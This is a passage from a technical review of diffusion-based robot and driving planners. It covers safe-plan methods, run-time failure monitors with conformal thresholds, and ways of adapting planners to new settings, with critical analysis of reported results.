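The states and actions come from the denoiser's estimate of a clean trajectory, so training now penalises jumps between neighbouring states. Zhang and Guo also favour recordings with high rewards and use the transition model to guide sampling.

The method averaged 87.9 on nine walking-robot datasets, compared with 77.5 for Diffuser. Removing only the transition penalty lowered the score by 1.5 to 3.7 points on the six datasets tested, so other changes account for much of the gain. The paper reports task scores but not how closely the plans follow the true dynamics.

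None of their tests adds an obstacle or withholds a context. A transition model fitted to the recordings has no information about a wall that appears later, and it may be wrong in states the robot never visited. Favouring high-reward recordings could make new obstacles harder to handle, because slow detours that were unnecessary during training would receive less weight.

The penalty could still complement a method that avoids obstacles. On the real arm, CS-Pi's projection covered collisions and joint positions but not joint speeds. About 2% of the commands in projected sequences exceeded the speed limits, compared with 0.08% in sequences that CS-Pi accepted without a final projection.

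### When no likely plan is safe

If $P(C)$ is zero, $p(\tau \mid C)$ is undefined, and no sampler can meet both requirements. The methods then fail in different ways, and they also need different information.

| Method | What it needs | What happens if no likely plan is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejection sampling | A test for safety | It uses up its budget without finding a plan |
| Viability filter | Training on that type of obstacle | It picks the best of a bad set |
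| Projection | A way to compute the nearest safe plan | The plan is safe but unlikely to do the task |
| NUDGE | Distances to obstacles and the robot's shape | The plan may collide or miss the goal |
| CS-Pi | A way to compute the nearest safe plan | The corrections stop shrinking, and the last plan is unsafe or unlikely |
| JM2D | A test for safety and a backup manoeuvre | No candidate pair has any weight, so the backup has to take over |

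CS-Pi's failure is the easiest to detect. In the hardest navigation scenario, its average correction fell from 4.1 to 2.9 and then stopped falling. A robot could be programmed to stop when this happens. NUDGE has no equivalent signal, so its plans need a separate collision check. That check should include the movement between planned positions, which the cost function leaves out.

Even the final projection was not fully reliable on hardware. Bhattacharya and colleagues used it for only 4.8% of action sequences, but these occurred in 15 of the 20 trials. Half of the projected sequences still overlapped an obstacle by more than 9.7 mm, because the solver found only an approximate solution. The controller also left the arm about 50 mm short of its commanded positions, so a plan with no predicted collision could still lead to a collision.

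## Detecting an unfamiliar context or a bad plan before acting

The methods in the previous section all need some description or experience of the new obstacle. Often neither is available, for example when someone has knocked the camera, an object is larger than usual, or the robot has ended up somewhere the recordings don't cover. A run-time monitor is meant to detect such situations from the planner's inputs and outputs. It computes a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Much of the evidence on these monitors comes from diffusion policies on robot arms.

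### Three things to check

A monitor can check whether the observation is unfamiliar, whether the generated plan is implausible, and whether successive plans are inconsistent or uncertain. One check isn't enough. For example, He and colleagues tested a cup-grasping policy that replayed a training motion even when shown a picture of a cat. The motion was plausible, and replaying it would keep successive plans consistent, so only a check on the observation, like the one in their lookup table, would be likely to raise an alarm.

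The table shows what one would expect from each check in five situations.

| Situation | Observation | Plan | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cat picture, and a replayed grasping motion | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A familiar start and goal, but a plan through a wall | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm if every plan does this |
| Plans that keep switching between two routes past a block | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
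| A harmless roll of tape, and the correct motion | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A newly closed doorway that the planner's input doesn't show | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The closed doorway defeats all three checks, so someone has to compare the plan with an up-to-date map.

### The restoration gap

In *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023), Lee and colleagues proposed an early check on whole plans. They add noise to a finished plan, let the diffusion model remove it, and measure how far the plan has moved. As with RCD's reconstruction error, the distance should be small for plans similar to the recordings. The restoration gap is the average distance over many draws of the noise:

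$$\text{gap}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\,\|\tau - R(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\|_2\,\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $R$ is the denoising process that starts from that noise level. The monitor rejects a plan if its gap exceeds a threshold $b$.

Too large a $\sigma$ makes a good plan look almost as bad as an infeasible one. In the earlier example of an obstacle at 0 with routes at 1 and −1, an ideal sampler always moves a state at 0 to one of the routes, so that state's gap is 1. A valid state at 1 has a gap of about 0.07 when $\sigma = 0.5$. When $\sigma = 2$, the sampler often moves it to the other route, and its gap rises to about 0.80.

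Lee and colleagues prove an error guarantee that pulls the other way. It assumes that the learned score has length at most $C$ for every feasible plan and at least $C + \Delta$ for every infeasible one. For plans of $d$ numbers, the difference must satisfy

$$\Delta \ge \frac{2(\sqrt{d} + q)}{\sigma}, \qquad q = \sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Setting $b = \sigma(C\sigma + \sqrt{d} + q)$ then keeps the rates of false alarms and missed bad plans at or below $2\delta$. The theorem as printed also allows any larger $b$, which can't be right, because a large enough threshold would never reject anything.

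The condition is hard to meet. For a maze plan of 1,536 numbers and $\delta = 0.05$, $\Delta$ must be at least $160/\sigma$, whereas the score of an ordinary noisy plan at that noise level has a length of only about $39/\sigma$. Raising $\sigma$ relaxes the condition, but it also makes valid plans more likely to come back as different routes. Checking the assumption requires already knowing which plans are infeasible, so the theorem is better read as motivation for the test than as a guarantee for a real robot.

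The direct evidence comes from the large Maze2D maze, where Diffuser's wall-crossing plans had larger gaps than its normal plans, and plans with larger gaps scored worse when executed. Lee and colleagues say they validated detection only in this simple setting.

### Repairing plans with the gap

The gap can also steer sampling. Computing it at every denoising step would take many extra passes through the network, so Lee and colleagues trained a second network, $G$, to predict it from a partly noisy plan. They then replaced the usual reward gradient with

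$$g = \nabla J(\tau^i) - \beta\,\nabla G(\tau^i, i)$$

which pushes the plan towards a high return and a small gap, with $\beta$ setting the balance.

A planner that follows a learned gradient can exploit errors in that gradient and produce a bad plan with a small predicted gap. To limit this, a second version penalises plans where a few transitions dominate the prediction.

| Task | Diffuser | Gap guidance | With the penalty |
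| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large maze, fixed goal | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Large maze, random goals | 141.2 | 148.3 | 150.9 |
| Medium maze, fixed goal | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Stacking blocks | 53.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Stacking blocks in a given order | 44.3 | 53.0 | 56.7 |

The gains are largest where Diffuser had the most room to improve. None of these tests withholds a context, though.

### Choosing among several plans

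If most plans are good, the planner can favor states that many of them share. Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) merge many plans into a tree in *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree*. Each plan is a branch, and states that are similar enough share a node. Every plan that passes through a node adds to its weight, but adds less for states further in the future. The robot moves to the heaviest node after its current position, discards the other branches, and adds new plans at the next step.

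In one example, 5 of Diffuser's 64 plans crossed walls, and the tree filtered out all five. Without extra training, the tree raised Diffuser's score in the large maze from 123.0 to 133.4 and its average on three block-stacking tasks from 51.4 to 60.2.

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing a bad state approaches zero as the number of plans grows. The proof assumes that errors in different plans are independent and that each state has a less than one-half chance of being bad. If 5 in 64 states are bad, the majority of 11 plans is bad in about one in 13,000 votes. If 60% are bad, the majority is bad 75% of the time, and adding plans raises that percentage. An unfamiliar context can easily break both assumptions, since all the plans may cross the same wall.

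Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, check each candidate's dynamics instead. Their method, SAGE, learns a short vector $z$ for each state and a predictor $f$ of the next vector. It scores a plan by the average prediction error over its first $K$ steps:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|f(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1}\|_1$$

SAGE drops the 20% of candidates with the largest errors, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest estimated return minus a small penalty on $E$. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the actions in a short stretch of a recording, the error identified that stretch with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99.

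Adding SAGE to a strong planner raised its average score from 81.6 to 84.5 in AntMaze and from 81.8 to 85.6 on kitchen tasks, while planning took 6.8% longer. In Maze2D, the gain from 161.6 to 163.1 could be due to chance. SAGE checks only the first ten steps of a plan, so it can miss a later jump through a wall until the robot gets closer. It also picks a candidate even when all of them are bad, and would need an absolute threshold to detect that case.

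### Denoising loss as an alarm

A related test, which takes less compute than the restoration gap, reuses the training loss. It adds noise to the generated actions and measures how badly the network estimates that noise, given the current observation. This requires a few passes through the network instead of a complete denoising run.

*Diff-DAgger* (2024) computes this loss for every training example and sets the threshold at a high quantile of the results. It calls in a human expert only after the loss exceeds the threshold several times in a row, which filters out brief fluctuations. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) applies a similar measure to states. It samples several trajectories from the current state, averages how well the model denoises them, and starts a recovery behaviour if the average is poor.

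The same network generates the actions and scores them, so a policy that confidently replays a familiar motion in an unfamiliar scene may still get a low loss. The cup policy would be a good test of this.

### Consistency over time

A diffusion policy usually predicts more actions than the robot executes before the next prediction. If it predicts 16 and the robot executes 4, the next prediction overlaps the previous one by 12 time steps. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, a monitor first published in 2024 that measures how much consecutive predictions differ where they overlap.

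Comparing one sampled sequence with the next would be misleading, because a policy can validly sample a left turn now and a right turn a moment later. STAC therefore draws a batch of sequences each time, up to 256, and computes a statistical distance $D$ between the two batches. It adds up these distances over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\left(\bar\pi_{ik}, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\right)$$

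Here $k$ is the number of actions executed between predictions, $t = jk$ is the current time, and $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the earlier and later predictions for the same moments.

Agia compared STAC with other scores on a task where two mobile arms close a box. Some of the boxes had proportions outside the training range.

| Score | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Accuracy |
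| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of the policy's image encoding | 94% | 70% | 78% |
| Variance of the generated actions | 26% | 96% | 72% |
| Denoising loss | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| STAC | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The similarity score raised an alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box, so it detected novelty and not failure. Denoising loss did nearly as well as STAC here. On a task that allows several valid strategies, pushing a T-shaped block into place, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns.)

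STAC misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. In tests where most failures were of this kind, such as the arms releasing a cloth before it covered an object, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Agia paired it with a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the task is progressing. Together they detected 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. The vision-language model, GPT-4o in some tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

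Because STAC adds up the distances over a run, some of its accuracy may come from failed runs lasting longer. Suppose each step adds 1 to the total, successful runs end after 20 steps, and the threshold is 22. A failed run that continues to step 30 will trigger an alarm at step 23 even if the policy behaved no differently than in a successful run.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Most of these monitors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, which needs only scores from successful runs. Suppose ten such runs had the following highest scores:

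2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.6, 4.1, 4.4, 5.0

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\delta$ with $M$ runs, the threshold is the $r$-th smallest score, where

$$r = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

For $\delta = 0.2$, $r = \lceil 8.8 \rceil = 9$, so the threshold is 4.4. A new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. Its score exceeds 4.4 only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

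The "+1" matters with only ten runs. Without it, the threshold would be the ordinary 80th percentile, which is the eighth score, 4.1, and the false-alarm probability would be 27%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses this uncorrected quantile, so it describes its error level as approximate. For $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 11, but there are only ten scores. Ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%, and guaranteeing 5% takes at least 19 runs.

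Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so some monitors use a threshold that varies over time. They average the scores of successful runs at each moment and add a margin based on how far the scores of other successful runs differed from that average.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. An unfamiliar setting can violate this assumption. If new lighting added 1.5 to each of the scores above, six of the ten successful runs would exceed 4.4, and the false-alarm rate would be about 60% instead of 18%. The shift may also be harmless. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that the scores of successful runs stayed similar on tasks not used in calibration.

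Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it perfectly.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced FAIL-Detect, which combines a score learned from successful data with a time-varying conformal threshold. They compared several scores, and two worked best:

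- **logpZO** trains a flow model to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. For an unfamiliar observation, the resulting noise vector tends to be too long, so its squared length is the score.
- **Random network distillation** trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on familiar inputs and worse elsewhere, so the difference between the two outputs is the score.

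The simulated tasks included fitting a square onto a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. Xu and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by raising the camera 10 cm partway through. The real robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill, and the unfamiliar conditions included a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it and a towel in a new colour.

The best score for each case reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. These figures are optimistic, because a user would have to choose a score before seeing the results. logpZO was the most consistent choice. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC. It also usually raised its alarm before an average successful run would have ended, while STAC generally raised its alarm later than that.

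False alarms were the main weakness in new settings. On the real arms, thresholds calibrated only on runs from familiar settings sometimes flagged nearly every successful run in an unfamiliar setting. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some justification. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but a team can't collect those runs before the robot first encounters that setting.

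An alarm may also come too late to prevent damage. In their examples, the score rose when the square slipped from the gripper or the arms dropped the hammer.

### FIPER

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that computes two scores. The first comes from applying random network distillation to the policy's encoding of the observation, and the second measures how uncertain the policy's actions are. FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps and, to reduce false alarms, raises an alarm only when both sums are too high.

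For the action score, FIPER samples many action sequences, sorts the positions for each future step into bins, and computes the entropy:

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in bin $c$. If half the samples go left of an obstacle at −1 and half go right at 1, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over eight bins between −1 and 1, it is 3 bits. The variance ranks these cases the wrong way round, at 1 for the two clear routes and about 0.33 for the aimless spread.

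Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones: folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task. Its average balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. The ranking is less certain for the real tasks, which had only 20 test runs each.

STAC scored 71% on the T-shaped block, far below the more than 90% that Agia reported on the same recorded runs. Römer and colleagues probably summed STAC's distances over a recent window instead of the whole run. They found that summing over the whole run can raise accuracy but delays the alarm, and that it works best when failed runs last much longer than successful ones.

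The next table shows how much the results depend on the threshold and on whether an alarm requires both scores or either one. Alarm time is a share of the maximum run length.

| Scores required | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Alarm time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both | Conformal constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
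| Either | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

FIPER's main results use the threshold in the first row, which treats each step separately and has no guarantee for the whole run. With it, 35% of successful runs triggered an alarm. If 10 of 100 runs fail, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type that did best across the test tasks, so results on a new task may be worse.

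The conformal band flagged 16% of successful runs, even though its target rates ranged from 1% to 10%. A likely reason is that most test runs took place in altered settings, which breaks the exchangeability that the conformal guarantee assumes. The observation score was also trained and calibrated on the same successful runs, which the guarantee doesn't allow.

The numbers don't show when each failure became unavoidable, so an alarm at 30% of the maximum run length may still come too late to prevent one. For a robot carrying a glass, the useful measure would be the time between the alarm and the glass falling.

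### What to do after an alarm

If one plan is implausible but the observation is familiar, sampling again takes little compute and may well produce a better plan. If the observation itself is unfamiliar, new samples will probably have the same fault, so it is safer to stop or ask for help.

**Stopping** suits an arm that can hold its position, but a humanoid can't simply stop in mid-stride. *BeyondMimic* (2025) reports that a humanoid under a diffusion controller tended to stay still after a fall or when something blocked it, which let people reposition it safely. A consistency monitor would probably not raise an alarm in those cases, because a motionless robot behaves consistently.

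When a detector flags a likely failure, the robot can ask a human to take over. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), a human operator takes control when the policy starts to fail, and the corrections become new training data. If FIPER triggered the requests at its more sensitive threshold, the operator would get many false alarms.

*Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) presents a planner that normally refines its existing plan. It makes a new plan only when the robot's actual state is too improbable under the old one, or when the old plan's estimated value has changed too much.

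A **fallback controller** can take over after an alarm, but it has to work in the situation that caused the alarm. In maze tests by Jung and colleagues, the safety filter RAIL succeeded much less often when its backup manoeuvre was poor. A fallback trained on the same recordings as the planner may fail in the same situations.

*Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) takes a riskier approach. Its policy predicts how the scene should develop and raises an alarm when the camera's view differs too much from the prediction. It then acts on the predicted scene for a while before trying to recover. This makes sense when a hand briefly blocks the camera, but if someone has moved the cup, the robot may spend that time reaching for the cup's old position.

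## Adapting a planner to a new setting

Stopping or asking for help is a reasonable response to an occasional unfamiliar scene, but it isn't practical for a delivery vehicle that has moved to a new town, where every scene may be unfamiliar. The vehicle's operator can either reuse what the planner has already learned, for example by choosing the most suitable of several trained versions, or train it further. Further training can improve plans in the new setting but cause forgetting, which means that plans in the old settings get worse.

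### Four regional experts on three new maps

*To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options on a diffusion planner for driving. The planner has a frozen base network and several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. All regions share one adapter, and each of the four training regions in Japan and elsewhere also has its own, called an expert. The test used three maps absent from training: a research campus, a suburb and an open park.

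The simplest policy always uses the expert from the nearest training region, which was Nagoya for all three maps. Li and colleagues compared it with eight schemes that choose or weight experts scene by scene. The table gives the average lateral offset, an error measure explained below, over 24 scenes, weighting each map equally.

| How the scheme chooses | Average offset |
| --- | --- |
| Always the nearest region's expert | 13.7 m |
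| Uncertainty, with a conformal threshold | 15.9 m |
| Distance from the lane's centre | 18.3 m |
| Lowest denoising loss | 21.7 m |
| Agreement among five samples (two versions) | 22.8 m |
| A classifier that uses scene features | 25.6 m |
| Highest training reward | 26.6 m |

The eighth scheme, a network trained directly on the offset, ran only on the park map. It chose the Nagoya expert almost every time and did about as well as the fixed choice.

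The classifier identified the four training regions perfectly but sent nine of ten suburban scenes to the wrong expert. Recognising familiar regions evidently didn't help it choose the right expert for a new one. Denoising loss, which works fairly well as a warning signal on some robot-arm tasks, had little correlation with the offset here.

Better selection among the four experts could not have helped much. Choosing the expert with the lowest offset for each scene in hindsight improved the average offset by only 0.9 m, and by 1.3 m on a larger set of 104 scenes. Selection might help more with a more varied set of experts.

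The nearest expert isn't always a good choice either. In a suburb beside the Kashiwa training region, the Kashiwa expert did 1.4 m worse than the Nagoya one. In a dense urban area near the Hongo region, the nearest expert had the largest offset of the four. The fixed choice probably did well on the three main maps because the Nagoya expert is strong rather than because it is nearby.

### What the offset measures

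Each plan covers 8 seconds at ten positions per second. If $y_t$ is the sideways distance from a straight line along the vehicle's initial lane, the lateral offset is

$$o(\tau) = \max_t |y_t|$$

The offset is the car's distance from a straight line along its initial heading, so it grows on a curve even when the car drives perfectly. A car following a curve of radius 100 m at 10 m/s travels 80 m in 8 seconds and ends with an offset of $100(1 - \cos 0.8)$, or about 30 m, while a parked car has an offset of zero.

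A lower offset can therefore mean that the plan follows the lane better, or that it fails to turn or hardly moves. The hindsight selection above has the same weakness, since it picks the expert whose plan has the lowest offset, which may not be the best plan.

### Twenty new scenes and two hundred old ones

Li and colleagues then trained all the adapters further on 20 scenes from the suburban map and 200 from the old regions, a mixture they call joint replay. The training maximised a reward for progress, route-following, comfort and safety, which can be computed from only a map and a route, so nobody had to record driving in the new suburb. Training took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

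The average offset over the three maps fell from 12.4 to 6.9 m on scenes held out of this training. The new scenes all came from one map, so part of the gain had to transfer to the other two. Li and colleagues also trained on the new scenes alone to separate their effect from that of the old scenes, and penalized weight changes to limit forgetting.

| Training | Offset on new maps | Increase in offset, summed over four old regions |
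| --- | --- | --- |
| None, nearest expert | 12.4 m | 0 m |
| New scenes, penalty on all weight changes | 4.0 m | 37.8 m |
| New scenes, penalty on changes to important weights | 8.2 m | 4.7 m |
| New and old scenes | 6.9 m | 0.9 m |

The new scenes account for the improvement on the new maps. Without replay of old scenes, the planner that did best on the new maps got worse by an average of 9.5 m in each old region. Replay almost eliminated this decline, but the improvement on the new maps was smaller than that planner's.

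The number of new scenes mattered too. Over three training runs, the average offset was 9.8 m with five scenes, 10.1 m with ten and 6.2 m with twenty. The standard deviation between runs fell from 5.1 m with five scenes to 1.2 m with twenty, so a good result with only five scenes could easily be luck.

### Low offsets from useless trajectories

Two other methods reached lower offsets than joint replay, but their trajectories were useless. One of them, TENT, keeps adjusting the network's normalisation parameters while the planner is in use, so that repeated samples for a scene agree more closely. A network that returns the same trajectory for every scene fully meets this aim. The other method uses a small network to set the same parameters from the vehicle's location.

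Li and colleagues exposed the problem by measuring how far each plan travelled and how much plans for different scenes differed.

| Planner | Offset | Distance travelled in 8 s | Average distance between plans for different scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest expert | 16.0 m | 167 m | 105 m |
| Nearest expert with TENT | 3.4 m | 175 m | 10 m |
| Parameters set from location | 5.3 m | 12 m | 73 m |
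| Parameters set from location, with TENT | 1.2 m | 4 m | 1 m |

The planner with the best offset barely moves. TENT alone passes a check on distance travelled but returns nearly the same path for every scene. An evaluation therefore needs to check both how far the planner travels and whether its path changes with the scene.

Joint replay's plans travel 187 m, so they are not stationary. But that distance implies an average speed of at least 84 km/h, and the vehicle used for the project's road tests is limited to 40 km/h. More progress isn't clearly an improvement at such speeds. The published comparison of plans between scenes doesn't include joint replay.

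### Better plans and worse driving

All the results on the Japanese maps are open loop, but Li and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test on nuPlan, a public driving dataset with recordings from four cities. They trained a related planner further on three cities and tested it on the fourth. When Singapore was held out, the offset there fell from 8.6 to 5.6 m. But in a simulator where other vehicles react, the driving score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying on drivable road fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

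Closed-loop scores fell in all four cities, significantly in three, so a lower offset is poor evidence of better driving. The drop in scores may not carry over to joint replay, because this training used the ordinary denoising loss and no scenes from the held-out city.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, got a very different result by training in a closed-loop simulator. Their driving policy isn't a diffusion planner, but the setting is similar. They built a simulator of Singapore from its map, speed limits and traffic density, then took a policy trained in Boston and trained it further by having copies of it drive among each other. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Closed-loop success in Singapore rose from 42% to over 90%, and the driving became more like that of local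 drivers.

To keep the driving humanlike, Wang and colleagues penalised departures from the Boston policy $\pi^0$:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective, and the divergence is large if the new policy almost never takes an action that the old one often took. Suppose the old policy turns left half the time at a junction and right otherwise. The divergence is 0.02 if the new policy turns left 40% of the time, and 1.61 if it turns left 1% of the time. The new policy can still make left turns that rare if the reward for doing so is large enough.

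Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, applied reinforcement learning to a diffusion policy that plans paths for a wheeled robot indoors. For each observation, the policy generates 16 candidate paths, and a reward function scores them against a local map made from the depth camera. Training then favours the candidates that score above the average of their group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

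Sheng and colleagues trained the robot in some simulated homes and tested it in others, where success rose from 52.0% to 58.7%. The gain is modest, perhaps because the robot was never trained in the test homes. The local map also contains only what the camera can see, so a path into a hidden obstacle may not be penalised.

### Training on successful attempts

A robot can also practise and learn from its successful attempts. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a two-level robot-arm system with a method called ORCHID. A diffusion planner takes a camera image and an instruction and generates eight future images as intermediate goals. A controller then produces the actions that lead from the current view to each image in turn.

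Each round has three steps:

1. Train the planner and the controller on the current dataset.
2. Let the robot try each task from many starting points, with up to five attempts at each, and keep the first success.
3. Add the successes to the dataset and train both networks again from scratch.

The tests used CALVIN, a simulated table with a drawer, a slider, two lights and three blocks. The initial dataset had 150 human demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, and every round added about as many successes. The next table shows success on single tasks and on chains of five tasks. In the last column, each round continues training the existing networks, using only the newest successes.

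| Rounds | Single tasks | Five in a row | Five in a row, newest data only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 71.3% | 57.3% |

A fourth round with longer training raised success on five tasks to 77.7%, compared with 74.9% for FLOWER, a pretrained robot model with about twice as many parameters. The version trained only on the newest data levelled off, but it also received much less training per round, so the lack of old data may not fully explain the plateau.

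Grislain and colleagues published plans for the same situations before and after three rounds. Before, the planner made both kinds of error described at the start of this report:

- **Feasible but wrong.** Told to move the slider left when it was already almost there, the planner generated images of the arm doing a different task, probably turning on a light. In other plans, the arm pushed or rotated the correct block in the wrong direction.
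- **Impossible.** Two blocks vanished from one plan. In another, the arm approached a blue block that turned red in the last image.

After three rounds, the plans for these situations matched the instructions and the robot succeeded. In another example, the plan was good both times, but the arm moved too imprecisely to succeed. These are selected examples, so they illustrate the change but don't show how often each error occurred.

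Results depended heavily on where the new attempts started. Two-thirds of the new data began where earlier trajectories had ended, with objects in unusual positions. When every attempt started from the standard reset instead, one round of training on the newest data raised success on the first task from 83.9% to 88.5%, but success on five tasks fell from 29.2% to 15.1% because each completed task takes the table further from its reset state.

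Grislain and colleagues also compared retraining the planner, the controller and both, using equal amounts of human data and first-round successes. Retraining only the planner lowered the average number of consecutive tasks completed from 2.69 to 2.45, although its goal images became easier to reach. Retraining only the controller raised the average to 2.86, and retraining both raised it to 2.89. By contrast, *DiPLO* (2026) reports that training only the planner raised success from 51% to 96% on tasks that combine walking with handling objects. That system used reinforcement learning instead of copying successes, which may explain the difference. It therefore makes sense to test both parts separately before deciding which to adapt.

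ORCHID needs some successful attempts to start from. If 20% of attempts succeed, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of including at least one success, but if only 1% succeed, that chance is 5%. With ten demonstrations per task in a simpler environment, ten rounds of ORCHID raised average success from 15.6% to 72.6%, but the success rate for block stacking began near zero and stayed there.

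The robot was tested at the same simulated table where it practised. These results therefore show what practice can achieve when the robot has access to the setting where it will work, but not whether what it learned would transfer to a new table.

### Preparing for changes before deployment

*Dreaming the Unseen* aims to make further training unnecessary. During the original training, its diffusion policy shares an image encoder with a world model, a network that predicts future observations from past observations and planned actions. The two train together on the sum of their losses:

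$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}}$$

with $\lambda = 1$. If an object moves unexpectedly, a tracker measures the displacement and the arm shifts by the same amount. The policy then acts on the predicted scene, in which the object never moved. For example, if a cup slides 25 cm to the left, the arm also moves 25 cm left and continues its familiar grasp.

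In simulation, the system succeeded in 73.8% of runs across ten tasks in which objects jumped outside their training range partway through. A standard policy with the same tracking succeeded in 23.9%. On a real robot arm, the system succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and the standard policy in 1.

Training with a world model barely raised the success rate by itself. Without tracking and predicted observations, the new policy succeeded in 1.3% of the simulated runs and the standard policy in 0.8%. The gain comes from tracking, which shifts the arm so that a familiar motion fits again, and from predicted observations, which replace the changed view in the policy's input.

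The simulated result is also optimistic, because the tests used the exact displacement and fixed the timing of the switches in advance. The real trials included detection and tracking, but each task still had to begin in a familiar arrangement, and the displaced object had to come to rest. The method also struggles if the gripper slips. It would probably not help with a new obstacle, since shifting a familiar motion doesn't create a route around it.

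### What each approach needs

| Approach | From the new setting | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing an expert | A location or an observation | Several trained experts |
| Joint replay | About 20 scenes with maps and routes | A reward and old scenes |
| Simulated self-play | A map and basic traffic information | A closed-loop simulator and a reward |
| ORCHID | Thousands of attempts, including failures | A test for success and some initial ability |
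| World-model policy | No data in advance | A tracker, a world model and a familiar start |

Attempts are the hardest requirement to meet on a physical robot. ORCHID's four rounds took about 3 million simulator steps, and a real arm would break many glasses over that many steps. Practising in a simulator avoids the damage but requires a simulator that matches the new setting.

A real robot also needs a way to recognise success. Grislain and colleagues suggest a vision-language model, but any failures it mistook for successes would enter the training data. Suppose it accepts every success and 10% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 20% of attempts, 29% of the accepted trajectories are failures, compared with about 1% if it succeeds in 90%. The labels are therefore least reliable in the most unfamiliar settings, where the robot fails most often and most needs them.

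### Checking for forgetting

A team can check for forgetting by choosing a fixed set of test situations from the old settings before any further training, then running the old and new planners on them. It should report results for each setting separately, because an average can hide a serious loss. *RECALL* (2026), a study of large robot models, trained a model only on newly collected recovery data. The best version's overall success rate was 28.4%, the average of 56.4% on the tasks it was supposed to retain and 0.4% on the tasks the new data covered. Including the old data in training preserved performance on the retained tasks and improved it on the new ones.

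Detecting a smaller loss in success rate takes more test runs. If success falls from 95% to 90%, 100 independent runs of each planner give a standard error of 3.7 points for the difference, which is too large to detect the fall reliably. With 500 runs each, the standard error is 1.7 points. Several training runs are also necessary, because forgetting varied widely between training runs for some of the methods Li and colleagues tested.

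A useful test set for an adapted planner covers task success, collisions, comfort and progress, measured in closed loop, because any single measure can miss a failure. Joint replay hardly changed the offset in the old regions, but offset doesn't measure comfort. In a separate study on 500 scenes from Kashiwa, Li and colleagues found that reward-trained adapters, including one trained with replay, broke comfort limits in 80% to 88% of scenes, compared with 0.8% for the base planner. Comfort scores can also mislead. During one road test, the vehicle crept 72 m and stopped, and its recording contained no comfort violations.

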